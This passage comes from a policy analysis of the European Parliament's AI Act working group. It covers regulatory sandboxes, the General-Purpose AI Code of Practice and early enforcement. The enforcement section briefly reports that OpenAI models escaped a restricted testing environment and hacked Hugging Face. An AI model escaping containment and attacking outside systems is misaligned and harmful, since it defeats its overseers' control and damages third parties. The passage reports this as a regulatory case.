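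The discussion on 15 April was narrower and covered regulatory sandboxes and the testing of AI in real-world conditions. Members of seven national parliaments spoke, according to Keuten, who was one of them. Lithuania had already written sandboxes into law and offered selected companies legal support during tests. Latvia had created a national AI centre with the power to set up sandboxes. Keuten said that "sandbox" was still mainly a buzzword in Belgium, and that policymakers there were mostly promising to study the idea.

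Kim van Sparrentak asked whether any countries were planning joint sandboxes, which the Act allows. A Portuguese member liked the idea as a way to share scarce experts, but no one is on record as saying their country was setting one up. Keuten identifies van Sparrentak as a member of the working group, which brings the number of publicly named members to seven.

Benifei told this meeting that only eight member states had named their contact authority by March, and described how much the national systems differed. Germany and Lithuania had chosen one market surveillance authority, while Spain and Ireland were dividing the work among several. Poland planned to create a new body, and its parliament would choose the head. Austria and Croatia had not named any authority.

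He asked whether national parliaments had scrutinised these choices, and whether the authorities had enough money and independence. Some replies were discouraging. An Italian member said parliamentarians could not always easily find out how far their country had got. The Portuguese member said the telecoms regulator his country had chosen did not yet have the necessary expertise.

The co-chairs wanted national parliaments to watch their governments but were wary of countries making their own AI rules. When a French member described a Senate bill on AI companies' use of copyrighted works, Benifei called the bill problematic because it would add to fragmentation. McNamara wanted national parliaments to have a say earlier, while EU laws were still being written.

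In the exchange, the group heard first-hand accounts that the Commission might not have volunteered. The speakers came from seven of the 27 member states, so they could not give a full picture of national enforcement.

### The Code of Practice

The clearest place to look for the group's effect is the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which the group followed from the first meeting to the final text. But only some of the interventions reported in the press came from the group, and several came from overlapping sets of MEPs.

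| Date | Intervention | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2024 | Request for the list of participants and a chance to comment | MEPs at the group's first meeting |
| 12 December 2024 | Requests for the second draft | The working group, through Benifei |
| 17 February 2025 | Criticism of the second draft | Benifei, reporting as co-chair |
| March 2025 | Letter on fundamental rights and democracy | Former negotiators of the Act |
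| July 2025 | Letter on late removals | A cross-party set of MEPs, including both co-chairs |
| 16 July 2025 | Statement welcoming the code | The two co-chairs |

The December report contains the most specific requests publicly attributed to the group itself. The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms to things like public health, security or fundamental rights. According to Stieffatre's *MEPs make their first reports on code of good practice*, the group wanted a clearer method for dealing with these risks, and wanted companies to have an independent expert assess the risks and the measures against them. Benifei added that the information companies had to share should make it possible to check models for bias and compliance with data protection law.

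These requests came late. The second draft was due the following week, so the drafters had little time to act on them.

When Benifei reported to IMCO again in February, he still had "serious concerns" about the transparency of training data and whether companies building on the models could get access to the information, according to Agence Europe's *Second version of AI Code of Practice struggles to align*. The article presents the criticism as his own view, and it is unclear from the public record whether he was also speaking for the group.

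The third draft caused a bigger dispute. The first two had treated large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk that companies needed to consider, and had also covered threats to democracy, although in different words. The third moved these risks to a list "for potential consideration" (Meyer, 2025, *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*).

In March 2025, eight people who had negotiated the Act objected in a letter to Henna Virkkunen of the Commission. They argued that the Act made assessing these risks mandatory and that a code could not change this, and they asked her to reject the code if necessary. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the signatories as the Act's former rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs.

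The letter did not come from the working group. Two of its signatories had left Parliament, and a third, Carme Artigas, had negotiated for the Council. Benifei signed it, but McNamara did not. Benifei told Meyer that he and other former negotiators had met the AI Office's experts the day before. He left the meeting thinking there was "space for improvement".

In early July, MEPs saw that the final version of the code of practice had changed again. They complained about the "last-minute removal" of public transparency measures and about weaker provisions on assessing and reducing risks, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers*. Bertuzzi describes their text as written questions to the Commission, and it appears to be the same document that Andrews calls a letter in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code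 of Practice*.

Andrews names five of the MEPs behind the letter: Benifei, McNamara, Voss, Lagodinsky and van Sparrentak. All except Voss are confirmed members of the working group, but neither account describes the letter as the group's. The MEPs also asked how the Commission could defend not consulting Parliament on the changes when most AI companies had reportedly received the full final draft. After nine months of meetings, the co-chairs apparently had less access to the text than those companies did.

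The Commission published the code on 10 July. Six days later the co-chairs welcomed it as a "compromise that retains core protections", according to MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act’s code of practice* (2025). CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* (2025) reports that they urged every provider to sign the code and apply it in full, and told the Commission and member states to resist attempts to dilute it. They still worried about how it would work in practice, according to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*.

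The tone changed quickly, probably because the text was now final and the companies had not yet decided whether to sign. Further criticism from the co-chairs could have given reluctant companies an excuse not to sign. The Commission and the AI Board later confirmed that the code was an adequate way to show compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

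No public evidence connects a particular change in the code to the group. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), and many of those stakeholders wanted similar things. For instance, MLex's *Civil society, academics ask to enhance transparency in EU code* (2025) reports that a coalition of civil society organisations and academics called for more public transparency two days before news broke of the MEPs' complaint.

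The drafters seem not to have followed one of the group's requests, which was for a clearer method on systemic risk. The final code contained less detail on companies' risk assessment frameworks than before, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*.

Benifei claimed some success, saying in a statement quoted by Andrews that important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright had made it into the final version. If MEPs got what they wanted on fundamental rights, the negotiators' letter and their meeting with the AI Office are a more likely cause than the working group. The distinction may have mattered less to the AI Office, which was hearing from Benifei both as a negotiator and through the working group.

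### Since August 2026

The AI Office faced a difficult case as soon as its enforcement powers took effect. In July, OpenAI models had escaped a restricted testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It was unclear whether the Act covered the case, because it generally exempts testing before a model's release, according to a New York Times article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

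In late August, the Commission began asking AI companies how they were complying. Uuk told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were reportedly among them. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called incidents at AI labs the first test of the rules' enforcement. By late November, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including how many incidents there had been and what the companies had changed in response.

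The working group exists to follow this kind of enforcement, but as of early December 2026 there is no public sign of what it has done. Press coverage since August mentions no meeting, report or statement by the group. Individual MEPs have spoken out. Voss said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, and Benifei and van Sparrentak pointed to gaps in the rules on who pays when AI causes harm.

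The group may well have questioned the AI Office in private. Parliament has also used its full committees for some high-profile cases. In spring 2026, for example, the full IMCO committee invited Anthropic to a hearing about Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*.

### Is it right to meet in private?

There are good reasons for closed meetings. Drafters can show MEPs unfinished work without the press reporting every sentence, officials can be more open about what is going badly, and MEPs can ask basic questions without an audience. Privacy matters more now that the AI Office is investigating companies and holds confidential information about their models.

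Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the group is doing its job. They do not know which requests the Commission has refused or how often members attend. Even basic information can be out of date. In spring 2026 Parliament's page included a press release from 11 March but still described the 4 February meeting as the latest, although Wiewiórowski had addressed the group on 4 March.

The AI Board also meets in private, but the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) gives a public account of the Board's November session. According to Uuk's summary, that account covers the topics, several of the speakers and a decision to elect future chairs for two years.

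The working group could do the same. Its co-chairs complained in 2025 that AI companies had privileged access to the Code of Practice, yet the public cannot see which companies have had access to the group. The group could fix that by publishing an agenda and a list of speakers after each meeting, without disclosing what anyone said.
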